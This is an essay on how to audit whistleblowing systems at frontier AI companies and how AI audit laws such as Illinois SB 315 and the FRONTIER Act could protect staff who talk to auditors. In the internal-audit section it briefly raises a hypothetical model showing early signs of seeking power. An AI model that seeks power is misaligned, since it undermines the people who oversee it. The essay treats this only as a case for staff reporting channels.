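ISO 37002, the international standard on whistleblowing systems, advises organisations on how to receive, assess, address and conclude reports. It also recommends that they monitor the system's performance, audit it internally at planned intervals, and have senior leaders review the results. It offers guidance rather than requirements, so a company can claim to follow it without having passed any test.

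International Standard on Auditing 240, which covers fraud in financial audits, requires auditors to ask management, and other staff where appropriate, whether they know of any actual, suspected or alleged fraud. A revised version, for financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, also requires auditors to understand the company's whistleblower programme if it has one. An auditor of an AI company could do both, asking about breaches of the safety framework instead of fraud. The seven steps below go further, because understanding how a programme is meant to work would not show which of the two explanations for the 12 reports is right.

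### 1. Read the policy and a sample of contracts

The auditor starts by comparing the policy with the contracts that staff signed. A company can make its contracts look good by showing the auditor this year's template while older agreements remain in force. The auditor should therefore choose signed copies at random from each year, including exit agreements, equity documents and contractors' agreements.

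A company's documents can also contradict each other. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored xAI's framework at 75% for a strong speak-up culture and quoted xAI's promise to let employees report "concerns about noncompliance" anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. But in November 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy covered only violations of law. An auditor with both documents could ask which one applies to an employee who reports a breach of the framework.

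The institute's questionnaire is also a useful checklist for this step. It asks whether a policy covers pressure to suppress safety concerns and whether it covers misleading statements to outsiders such as regulators and evaluators. The second question matters particularly to an auditor, whom the company may have misled.

### 2. Send a test report

The auditor next sends a made-up report through the anonymous channel, claiming, for example, that staff are using a model before a required test. The report should accuse no real person, and one non-executive director should know about it beforehand so that it doesn't set off a real emergency. The auditor then records how long the company takes to acknowledge the report, who reads it, which category it goes into and whether anyone asks a sensible question. If the report reaches the manager who approved the model, the auditor has found a serious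 flaw without putting an employee at risk.

Staff who handle reports may guess that a report arriving during an audit is a test, and treat it unusually well. Auditors can reduce this problem by sending three test reports over six months and comparing their treatment with that of real reports. A test also can't reveal retaliation, because there is no employee to punish.

The auditor can test training in a similar way. A former insider said that managers at their company would automatically learn if someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a page from its campaign for companies to publish their policies. A volunteer could sign up for the course while the auditor checks who is notified.

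### 3. Interview staff whom the auditor selects

If management chooses the interviewees, the auditor will probably meet people who are happy with the reporting system. The auditor needs the full staff list, including contractors and people who left in the past two years. The auditor should draw names from it at random, with extra names from the safety teams.

Practical questions work better than asking people whether they trust the company. The auditor can ask engineers how they would report a skipped test, who would read the report, and what happened to the last person they know of who reported something. If ten people answer in the same phrases, management has probably briefed them. Some briefing is harmless, since staff should know how the channel works, but the auditor can ask when they were briefed.

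Random interviews are unlikely to reach the people who have used the reporting system. If 12 of 3,000 employees made a report, 30 random interviews have only about an 11% chance of including any of them. The auditor therefore has to invite known reporters separately, using a message that doesn't reveal to their managers who received it. But interviewing only reporters would leave out employees who saw a problem and didn't report it.

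### 4. Run an anonymous survey

A survey can reach those people. It should ask whether employees saw a serious safety problem in the past year, whether they reported it, and if not, why not. Suppose 1,000 of the 3,000 employees answer and they are typical of the rest. If 15 employees saw a problem and 12 reported it, about 5 respondents will have seen one and about 4 will have reported it. If 240 employees saw a problem and 12 reported it, about 80 respondents will have seen one and about 4 will have reported it.

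The second result would be strong evidence even if the respondents were not typical. Even if none of the other 2,000 employees saw anything, 80 people would still have seen a problem, and at most 12 would have reported one. The first result is less conclusive, because the most frightened employees may be the ones who didn't answer. It is therefore easier for a survey to establish that many people stay silent than to rule this out.

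Employees may stay silent for reasons other than fear. Eighty people may have seen the same skipped test and left it to one colleague to report. The survey should ask in general terms what they saw and whether they thought somebody else had reported it. It should also list possible reasons for not reporting, such as "I didn't know how", because training can help people who don't know how to report but would do little for those who fear a particular manager.

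A company can make the results look better by sending the survey from its own system, where staff expect it to track their answers, or by publishing only an average. The answers of forty frightened safety researchers would hardly change the average at a company with 3,000 employees. The auditor should host the survey, report the safety teams' answers separately, and withhold results for any group small enough to identify someone.

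Outsiders who try to survey an AI company's staff without its agreement can meet resistance. Transformer reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI contacted its employees. An auditor should make sure the audit contract includes the right to contact all staff.

### What surveys of AI staff have found

Little public data exists on whether AI staff trust their companies' reporting channels. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier companies and found that a large share did not know about or understand the internal systems. It did not publish how many people it interviewed or how it chose them. In an anonymous survey, one insider told AIWI that it felt "uncomfortable" to ask about the procedures. Another expected people who made official reports to face subtle, indirect consequences rather than open retaliation such as dismissal.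 An auditor could use these answers to develop questions, but not to determine how common the fears are.

A more systematic survey may help. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

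The respondents will be volunteers, so the results may overrepresent people with a grievance and people who already trust AIWI. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it will not compare or rank the companies. The results may therefore describe the industry without helping an auditor judge any one company.

The survey also shows a problem any auditor would face, which is confirming that respondents are insiders without identifying them. To keep out impostors, AIWI asks trivial questions that only insiders could answer and checks for inconsistent responses. It promises to collect no metadata, but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. A cautious employee might notice the contradiction and stop filling in the survey. An auditor with a staff list can avoid this conflict by giving every employee an identical-looking code that proves employment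 but that the auditor can't connect to a name.

### 5. Review case files

With only 12 reports, the auditor can read every file. At a company with hundreds, the auditor should draw a random sample weighted toward safety reports and retaliation complaints. In each file, the auditor checks whether the investigator had a conflict of interest, whether the facts support the outcome, and whether the company fixed the problem. If the company closed a case by promising to run a missing test, the auditor asks for the results.

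Closing dates need particular care. NAVEX warns that when an organisation closes a case on the day it arrives, another department is often still investigating it. Same-day closures made up between 15% and 25% of cases in each of NAVEX's categories in 2025. A company with many of them can report a short median closing time while people wait months for an answer.

The auditor can't find unlogged reports in the files, so they start from known problems and check whether each one is in the log. Good sources are Slack messages, incident reports to the state, questions at staff meetings and press coverage. AIWI identified sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously raised AI safety concerns through journalists. If one of those concerns came from the example company and is missing from the log, an employee may have preferred a journalist to the internal channel.

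If the company withholds files because its lawyers ran the investigation, the auditor should state how many are missing and which broad subjects they cover. If the missing files include every report about safety, the auditor can learn little from the rest about how the company treats such reports.

### 6. Compare the later careers of reporters and similar colleagues

A manager who retaliates rarely records it in the case file, so the auditor has to look at what happened to employees after they reported concerns. For each of these employees, the auditor finds several colleagues who had the same job, seniority and performance rating before the report, and compares their departures, pay, equity awards, promotions and access to unreleased models over the next two years. The auditor needs this comparison because staff at AI companies change jobs often, and some of the employees who reported concerns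 would have left anyway.

Suppose that 4 of the 12 reporters left within two years, compared with 6 of 36 similar colleagues. Reporters left at twice the rate, but a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five even if reporting made no difference. The auditor should treat the gap as a reason to interview the four who left, not as proof of retaliation.

The same arithmetic weakens the company's claim that it has no known retaliation. If each reporter independently suffers retaliation with probability *p*, the chance that all 12 escape it is (1 − *p*)¹², which equals 5% when *p* ≈ 0.22. Even if the company retaliated against 22% of reporters, then, all 12 would escape it about one time in twenty. This makes 22% the 95% upper bound on the true rate. The rate may well be zero, but 12 reports are too few to show it. The company would need 59 reports without retaliation to lower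 the bound to 5%, which would take nearly five years at 12 a year.

The 22% bound holds only if the company notices every case. If it notices only half of them, the bound doubles to about 44%. The company also can't follow the careers of anonymous reporters. With the usual share of anonymous reports, only about five of the 12 reporters would have given their names, and 0 cases in 5 is consistent with a true rate of up to 45%. These figures also exclude employees who kept quiet because they expected punishment, perhaps from a worse manager.

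Companies can influence this comparison too. A manager can leave a reporter's salary and title alone but give her no meaningful work, or wait to retaliate until the two years are over. The company can also remove former employees who signed settlements from the data. The auditor should choose the comparison group, insist on a full list of employees who have left, and ask reporters what work they now do.

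### 7. Report to the board

The auditor should present the findings to the non-executive directors without managers in the room. Brundage and colleagues want boards and executives to receive full audit reports, even when the public gets a redacted version, and want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors. Both ideas need adjusting here, because a full report could identify the people who filed complaints about those executives. The auditor can give managers the general findings to check and also remove identifying details from the board's version.

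A company can weaken even a damning report by having its top lawyer summarise it in two slides. To prevent this, the auditor should deliver the report directly to the directors and return after six months to check what they did about it.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that audit findings should include the assumptions they depend on and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. They recommend periodic reviews of slow-changing things such as safety culture, with extra reviews after major events. For a reporting system, such events would include the appointment of a new head of compliance or the dismissal of someone who had recently raised a concern. OpenAI's board could learn little from an August 2026 survey about how willing staff were to speak after the October dismissals.

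### An internal audit function as recipient

Outside auditors leave when their audit ends, so a permanent team could do some of this work. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes that developers set up a team that evaluates their risk management, is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The head of this team would tell the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are. Schuett found no public evidence that frontier developers had such a team when he wrote, although some may have created one since.

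Schuett suggests that the internal audit team could also receive whistleblowers' reports. In his example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire him if he speaks up. The engineer could go to internal audit, which would take the matter to the board. Schuett argues that staff would trust this team more than other departments because it doesn't answer to management. Sensitive information would also stay inside the company, so confidentiality would be less of an obstacle than with an outside recipient.

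Schuett acknowledges that receiving such reports is not a typical role for internal audit. He also warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence the team, and that few people know both auditing and AI. A team that runs the reporting channel can't independently audit it, so an outside auditor should carry out the seven steps if internal audit receives the reports. If the company wants internal audit to check the system every year, someone else, such as a non-executive director, should receive them.

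### What companies tell the public

People outside the company need some of these results too. AIWI sorts companies by how much they publish about their reporting systems:

- **Level 0:** the company says that it has a policy, forbids retaliation in general terms and gives contact details.
- **Level 1:** it publishes the policy itself, including who and what it covers, how investigations work and which rights staff can enforce.
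- **Level 2:** it publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, retaliation complaints, the share of reporters who later left, and surveys of staff trust. It also describes its reviews of the system and the improvements it made.

The levels measure openness, not quality. A company could reach level 2 by publishing figures showing that half of the people who reported concerns left within a year.

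In June 2026, AIWI placed OpenAI at level 1 and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI at level 0 in its table. It still gave Anthropic a "no" for level 1 despite the partial policy the company had published in December. None of the six was at level 2, so outsiders can't compare any of them with NAVEX's benchmarks. Publishing such data is fairly common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports.

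Anthropic may be the closest to level 2. In its December 2025 policy, it promised to verify compliance through "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews". It had also informally shared some information about the system's use during a review with METR. AIWI notes that Anthropic would be the first AI company to reach level 2 if it regularly published usage and outcomes, but that it had not explained what it would measure.

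A company with few complaints has a legitimate reason to be cautious about publishing figures on them. If the example company announced that it had upheld one retaliation complaint, colleagues could probably work out who had made it. It could publish three-year totals instead, along with the survey results and the number of case files it withheld from the auditor.

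## Writing whistleblower provisions into an AI audit law

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on the company's consent. A company can choose a narrow reporting policy or refuse to let an auditor survey its staff. A legislature that requires audits could require these safeguards too. Illinois, the first state to require audits, put whistleblower protections in the same law but did little to connect them to the audits.

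### What Illinois enacted

SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement begins a year later. Under the text engrossed by the Illinois General Assembly, a large developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the audit should cover cases where managers skipped a test the framework called for.

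The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the Act does not limit how long a developer may keep the same auditor, or how much of the auditor's income may come from one client.

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking, make the auditor read documents on its premises, and impose confidentiality requirements. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls, including the power the developer gives to the senior staff who implement the framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

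The whistleblower section of Illinois's frontier AI safety law largely follows California's SB 53. It uses the same reasonable-cause standard to protect covered employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act, and adds the state's emergency management agency as a recipient of reports. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists enhanced internal reporting among Illinois's additions to the common state template, but SB 53 already required almost the same channel.

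Illinois left out SB 53's provisions on burden of proof, legal fees and quick court orders, which help a worker win in court. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for listed violations, which include failing to hire an auditor and failing to follow the framework but not retaliation. The Act also gives nobody a new right to sue.

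The older Illinois Whistleblower Act fills much of this gap. It lets all employees sue, including those outside the safety team. It requires only a good-faith belief that the employer is breaking the law or endangering the public, a lower standard than SB 315's reasonable cause. It also protects employees who only threaten to report. A safety researcher in Chicago may therefore do better to rely on this general law than on SB 315, which was written for safety staff.

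### Whether a worker can safely talk to the Illinois auditor

If the researcher who found the empty results folder worked in Chicago and told the auditor about it in 2028, SB 315's whistleblower section would not protect her, because it doesn't list the auditor as a recipient of protected reports. The clause on the auditor's access wouldn't help either, since it mentions materials but not staff.

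A sentence that SB 315 adds to the Whistleblower Act might protect her. It forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for disclosing, in good faith, any violation of the new AI law. The sentence lists no recipients, so read literally it protects her if she tells the auditor, and perhaps even a newspaper. A court might hesitate to read it that broadly, because the legislature listed recipients carefully elsewhere in the same law.

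The sentence also doesn't require that the employer committed the violation. It could therefore protect a junior employee whom the audit firm fires for revealing that the developer broke the law. The rest of the Whistleblower Act would help her less, because it mostly concerns the practices of a person's own employer.

Another provision of the Whistleblower Act protects reports to a "supervisor in an organization that has a contractual relationship with the employer". An audit firm has such a relationship with the developer. However, the provision appears to apply only if the supervisor makes the employer aware of the report, which the researcher may want to avoid.

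A lawyer could make good use of these provisions, but an employee deciding whether to answer an auditor's question needs something simpler. An Illinois employment law also may not protect people who work in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. In that case, the audit would cover the whole company, but the law would protect only employees in its Illinois office.

It is also unclear whether the auditor may report a violation to the state. The Act lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements and makes no exception for such a report. The attorney general receives only a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditor also doesn't have to test the whistleblower channel, because the audit covers the section on frameworks and the channel is in a different section. An auditor could justify a test as part of assessing internal controls, but a company that wanted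 a narrow audit could object.

The Act also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but employees report under section 20, and section 30 covers something else. The state might have to rely on another exemption to keep a whistleblower's report confidential. The error may be due to haste, since the first of the bill's four floor amendments came on 11 May and the House passed the bill on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

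### How other bills separated audits from whistleblowing

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required annual audits and, in some respects, protected whistleblowers more broadly than the laws that followed. It covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. It would have protected their warnings to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner about an unreasonable risk, even if the developer had complied with every law, but not their reports to the auditor.

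In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. He then convened a group of experts, who published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It suggested that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports of risk, as in cybersecurity, as well as reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 kept whistleblower protection, but the legislature removed an audit requirement from the bill before passing it.

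The first version of New York's RAISE Act, from March 2025, also included audits and protection for employees, but the version the legislature passed that June had neither. A likely reason for dropping the protection is that section 740 of New York's Labor Law already covers former employees and individual contractors, and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public. But section 740 protects only reports to supervisors and public bodies, not reports to private auditors. If New York brought back the audits, it would have to deal with this gap.

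Michigan's HB 4668, introduced in June 2025, also paired annual audits with whistleblower protection. Two other California bills focused more on the auditors. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state license private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, as amended in 2025, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and banned them from punishing employees for reporting an auditor's violations. Such a ban would help a junior auditor whose boss tells her to delete a finding that might upset the client.

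In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that takes a similar approach. One part of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is titled "Transparency, Independent Verification, and Whistleblower Protections". According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft took its whistleblower provisions, among others, from existing bipartisan bills.

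In July, the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as the legislative text for one part of the draft. The bill includes the draft's audits but not its whistleblower protections. None of the nine sections listed in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) is about whistleblowers.

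| Law or bill | Independent audit | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, vetoed 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Removed before passage | Yes |
| RAISE Act, New York | Removed before passage | Removed before passage |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Great American AI Act, federal draft, June 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, federal bill, July 2026 | Yes | No |

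The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives auditors better access to staff than Illinois does but, oddly, doesn't stop a company from firing an employee after an interview. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need continuing assessments by a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. Both auditors and verifiers would have a right of access to "personnel" as well as records and systems. A developer that refused access to a licensed verifier could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

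### Who supported and opposed these laws

SB 315 had little opposition in the legislature, passing the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. The Republican leaders of both chambers were among its sponsors. The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

SB 1047 was much more controversial. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic, after winning amendments, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The argument was mostly about liability for harm and whether a state should regulate model development at all. The whistleblower provisions attracted less criticism, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, reused the idea in SB 53 within months. This suggests protecting staff is politically easier than requiring audits, although the FRONTIER Act's sponsors made the opposite choice.

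These votes and endorsements concern whole bills, so they don't show what companies would think of a clause that specifically protects staff who talk to auditors. No legislature appears to have voted on such a clause.

### Whom to protect

A drafter can limit whistleblower protection to the safety team, as California's and Illinois's AI laws do. A small group is easier to train in handling confidential information, and safety staff are the most likely to understand what they see. A company may also fear that a broad definition would let any of several thousand workers present a complaint about their boss as a safety concern.

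An audit can need evidence from anyone. An engineer who has been using an untested model may never have worked on safety, and the person who can confirm that no test ran may be a contractor. A narrow definition of who is protected also makes courts decide whether someone's job qualifies before they consider retaliation. A broad definition seems better in an audit law, because the additional people it protects would be speaking to an auditor who already has to keep the company's secrets.

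The clause should forbid retaliation against the auditor's staff by both their own firm and the developer. The firm may want to please its client, and the developer may ask the firm to remove a difficult team member.

### Which reports to protect

A law that protects only reports of lawbreaking is the easiest to apply, since courts know how to decide whether a statute forbids something. Companies can also train managers to recognise such reports. However, AI law is new, and a model may be dangerous in a way that no legislature has foreseen, so an employee who reports the danger might not be protected.

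Protecting reports of danger solves this problem, but nearly every major release will worry somebody, and judges are poorly placed to decide whether a worry about a new model was serious.

Breaches of company policy are usually easier to prove than dangers, but a law that protected only reports of such breaches would discourage strong policies. Suppose two developers both fail to test whether their models can help someone make biological weapons, and only the first had promised to. Only the first developer's staff would be protected if they reported the missing test. The second developer would face less legal risk because it had promised less, which would give the first a reason to weaken its policy.

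The drafter can avoid this by protecting reports of all three kinds, so that a company gains little by weakening its policy. The law could also protect reports about breaches of internal rules outside the framework without fining the company for those breaches, since fines probably discourage companies from making ambitious promises more than protecting reports does.

An audit law should also protect employees who take part in an audit, whatever they say, unless they knowingly make false statements. Most employees who talk to an auditor are answering questions rather than reporting wrongdoing, often without knowing which answers will embarrass the company. If a researcher truthfully says that she doesn't know where the test results are, she has alleged no violation or danger, but a manager may still blame her for the resulting audit finding.

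### How sure a worker must be

A reasonable-belief standard excludes reports that no sensible colleague would make. It protects managers from wild accusations and gives workers a reason to check the facts first. An honest-belief standard is easier to meet, so an employee who expects to be fired could gain protection by filing a flimsy report.

The case for an honest-belief standard is much stronger when the report goes to an auditor, who can check the folder in an hour and must keep the tip confidential, so a mistaken report does little harm. Telling a worker to investigate first can do more harm, because she may search files she has no permission to open or alert the person who skipped the test. The company can still dismiss a poor performer if it can prove that it would have done so without the report.

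The law could require workers to have an honest belief in what they report to auditors and a reasonable belief in what they report to regulators. But two standards can leave some workers unprotected, as they may under SB 53, and one standard for every confidential recipient is simpler.

### Whether the auditor should receive reports

Companies have a fair argument against protecting disclosures to auditors. An auditor is a private firm without a regulator's powers or public accountability, and it may also work for competitors. Staff might think that telling the auditor is the same as telling the state, and then do nothing more if the auditor ignores them. Managers may also try to keep interviews short if they know that any interview could produce a protected accusation.

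The case for protecting reports to the auditor is stronger in a law that relies on audits. The auditor already has access to the systems and the expertise to understand a technical complaint. Many employees will also find it easier to answer an auditor's question than to call an attorney general. If the law protects reports to others but not to the auditor, it gives workers a reason to bypass the person the state requires to check the company.

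The definition of an auditor must include subcontractors. The FRONTIER Act makes a subcontractor "stand in the place of" the licensed verifier to pass on the verifier's duties, but a drafter could use the same wording to extend protection to employees who talk to the subcontractor.

### What the auditor must pass on

If auditors had to send every allegation to the state, managers would treat them as investigators and tell them less. Employees might also stay quiet because they would lose control over what happened next. But if auditors had no duty to act on allegations, a firm that wants to keep its client could file a tip away and do nothing about it.

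Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act is a compromise. An auditor who finds signs of illegality first informs management and the board's audit committee. If the company fails to correct a serious violation, the auditor reports to the full board, which must tell the SEC within one business day. If the board doesn't, the auditor must tell the SEC.

The FRONTIER Act gives licensed verifiers a similar role. They may refer violations of the verification rules to the attorney general, and must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. They must also file a supplemental report within seven days if new information leads them to determine that certain earlier statements by the developer are no longer accurate. An employee's tip could start that process. An ordinary compliance auditor under the bill would have none of these duties.

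A state could combine the two approaches by setting a short deadline for emergencies and giving the company a chance to correct other problems. The law must also override any confidentiality agreement between the company and the auditor, because the agreement may otherwise forbid what the law requires.

### Confidentiality

A company facing an accusation wants to know who made it so that it can ask questions and correct misunderstandings. But people with something to lose will tell an auditor little if the auditor can't promise them confidentiality.

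The law can require the auditor to keep the source's name from the company and forbid the company from trying to find it out, both of which would otherwise be voluntary promises. If a court later needs to hear from the source, a judge can decide whether to reveal the name.

### Proof and remedies

A worker who sues for retaliation normally has to prove the employer's motive. Companies can argue that this is fair, since a rule that presumes guilt could force them to keep or pay off incompetent staff. That concern is serious at a company where one careless engineer could expose a model's weights.

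Workers struggle to prove retaliation because the evidence about motive is in managers' messages and memories. Once a worker has linked their report to the company's decision, SB 53 shifts most of the burden of proof to the company. A company that keeps good records can still meet that burden when it dismisses someone for a real security breach.

The size of the remedy also affects whether the law deters retaliation. Suppose a company faces a $1 million penalty for skipping a required test, and a researcher there knows about it. Managers think the state has a 60% chance of finding out if she stays, and 20% if they fire her and frighten her colleagues. Firing her therefore reduces the expected penalty from $600,000 to $200,000. If she has a 25% chance of suing and winning, the award would have to exceed $1.6 million for retaliation to cost the company more than it saved. Her lost equity could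 be worth that much, though her lost wages may not be.

These numbers are invented and most managers don't calculate like this, but the example shows why Illinois should have included retaliation in its list of penalties. Under the current list, the state can fine a developer for violating its framework but not for firing the person who revealed the violation. Businesses may object that large awards attract weak claims and that legal costs alone can force a settlement. A drafter could partly address this by tying the award to what the worker lost, as the pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act does with double back pay.

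### Waivers and notice

Companies like private arbitration because it can be quick and keeps technical secrets out of a courtroom. Some workers prefer it for the same reasons. But workers who had to accept arbitration before any dispute arose didn't meaningfully choose it.

A state can void contract terms that forbid workers from talking to the auditor. It probably can't ban forced arbitration, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state laws that single out arbitration agreements. Only Congress can reliably ban it. A state drafter who includes such a ban should put it in a separate sentence, so that a court can strike it and leave the rest in force.

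Illinois requires developers either to post a notice of rights in the workplace or to send one to each covered employee every year and get an acknowledgement. This costs little, but the company has to decide which employees are covered. An engineer who doesn't receive the notice may conclude that he has no rights, even though the general whistleblower law protects him. A notice to everyone will bore many readers, but it would be more useful if it arrived just before the audit with the auditor's contact details.

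### A model clause

The following clause puts these choices together. A legislature would have to adapt the terms to its own definitions.

> 1. **Protection.** A developer or auditor may not punish a worker, or threaten to, for (a) giving the auditor information in connection with an audit, or (b) telling the auditor, a public authority or a manager about something the worker honestly believes is a violation of law, a breach of the developer's safety policies, or a serious danger to the public.
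> 2. **Definitions.** "Worker" means a current or former employee or contractor of the developer or the auditor. "Auditor" means anyone the developer allows to examine its safety or compliance, including subcontractors.
> 3. **Action on reports.** The auditor must report an imminent danger to the attorney general within 72 hours. It must report any other credible violation to a non-executive director, and to the attorney general if the developer has not corrected it within 30 days. No agreement may prevent these reports.
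> 4. **Confidentiality.** The auditor may not identify the worker to the developer without the worker's consent or a court order. The developer may not try to identify the worker.
> 5. **Proof.** If the worker shows that a protected act contributed to a decision, the developer or auditor must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway.
> 6. **Remedies.** The worker may sue for reinstatement, restored access, double back pay, lost equity and legal fees. The attorney general may seek the same penalty as for a breach of the framework.
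> 7. **Contracts and notice.** No agreement may waive these rights. The developer must write them into its contracts with all workers, wherever they work, and must send every worker this section and the auditor's contact details before each audit.
> 8. **Limits.** This section does not protect a statement the worker knows is false, or the copying of model weights.

Paragraph 7 is meant to solve the geographical problem. An Illinois court may be unable to apply Illinois employment law in San Francisco, but if the researcher's contract contains the promise, she could enforce it in California. A developer might challenge Illinois's power to dictate contracts elsewhere, and the state might lose.

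OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 are a hard case for the clause. METR was examining an incident with OpenAI's permission, so it would count as an auditor, and so would Ryan Greenblatt while he worked as METR's contractor. Tomek Korbak's messages to them about the inquiry would be protected under paragraph 1(a), even if he alleged no wrongdoing. OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him for another reason.

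Mikita Balesni's discussions with Greenblatt about a different subject would probably fall outside paragraph 1(a), because they were unrelated to the audit. Jasmine Wang would have a claim only if she could show that something she reported contributed to her dismissal. The clause would not establish whose account is true in any of the three cases.

OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, and the clause doesn't specify what happens when a worker gives protected information through an unapproved app. A company could ban every practical channel and then punish staff for using them, but it also needs some control over where its secrets go. Paragraph 8 could add: "A developer may enforce a reasonable rule on secure channels if it gave workers a confidential channel to the auditor and applies the rule equally to everyone."

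### The dispute over publishing audit results

Developers don't want audit reports to reveal trade secrets or weaknesses that attackers could exploit. They have a point, since a report on why a safeguard failed may also show how to defeat it. People who rely on the reports reply that a company can use the same argument to hide embarrassing findings.

Illinois lets the developer make the redactions. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, but the Act creates no procedure for challenging a redaction. The state also gets the redacted version, so officials may be unable to tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a skipped test.

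The FRONTIER Act is stricter with the largest developers. The licensed verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. Officials could ask for the unredacted version and supporting material, so they could see important details that redactions might keep from the public. If an official thought a redaction in the public copy was too broad, the Commerce Department would have to review it within 30 days.

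Publication can also expose a whistleblower. Illinois requires the report to explain which kinds of information the auditor reviewed, and a reference to "an interview with the biosecurity team" might identify someone. The Act doesn't expressly list privacy as a permitted reason for redaction, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets companies remove personal information from public copies of the verifiers' reports. Under either rule the developer receives the full report, so the auditor has to leave identifying details out from the start or put them in a separate annex that only the attorney general receives.

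### Federal proposals to override state audit laws

The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding third-party auditing, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the bill targets. DLA Piper had already warned that the June draft could override all three.

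Supporters of a single federal law argue that a model works the same way in every state. A developer subject to several different audit laws may spend its experts' time on paperwork, and there are few qualified auditors to share. But a weak federal law would leave states unable to fix its gaps, and one gap in the bill is its lack of whistleblower protection.

Whistleblower protection is not one of the three areas, so the state bans on retaliation would probably survive, but they would protect less. SB 315 covers reports of violations of its own rules, and few violations would be left to report if federal law overrode the duties to follow a framework, hire an auditor and report incidents. It would still protect staff who warn of catastrophic danger.

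General whistleblower laws would become more important. The bill preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers. California's and Illinois's general whistleblower laws protect reports of federal violations as well as state ones. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to follow their frameworks, so an engineer who told a government agency about the skipped test would be reporting a federal violation. He could then use the state's general law if the company punished him.

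A state clause that protects staff who talk to AI auditors is more vulnerable, because a court might treat it as a regulation of third-party auditing. A state could reduce that risk by putting a broader sentence in its general whistleblower law: "An employer may not retaliate against a worker for giving information to anyone who conducts an audit that state or federal law requires." This sentence would cover banks and hospitals as well as AI companies, and it would protect workers who talk to a federally licensed verifier.

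Illinois has a milder way to avoid duplicate audits. The state can designate a federal law as an equivalent, and a developer that follows that law then counts as complying with SB 315 to that extent. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the federal law must include independent audits, a condition missing from the comparable rules in California and New York. But Illinois does not require the federal law to include whistleblower protection. A developer might argue that following the federal law also excuses it from the Illinois whistleblower section. Morrison Foerster reads federal compliance as replacing only the corresponding state requirements, which is the more natural reading, and legislators could rule out the developer's argument by adding one sentence to the law.

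The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan, and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If its sponsors reintroduce it, they could restore the connection between audits and whistleblowers by adding a protection for staff next to the provision that gives auditors access to them.
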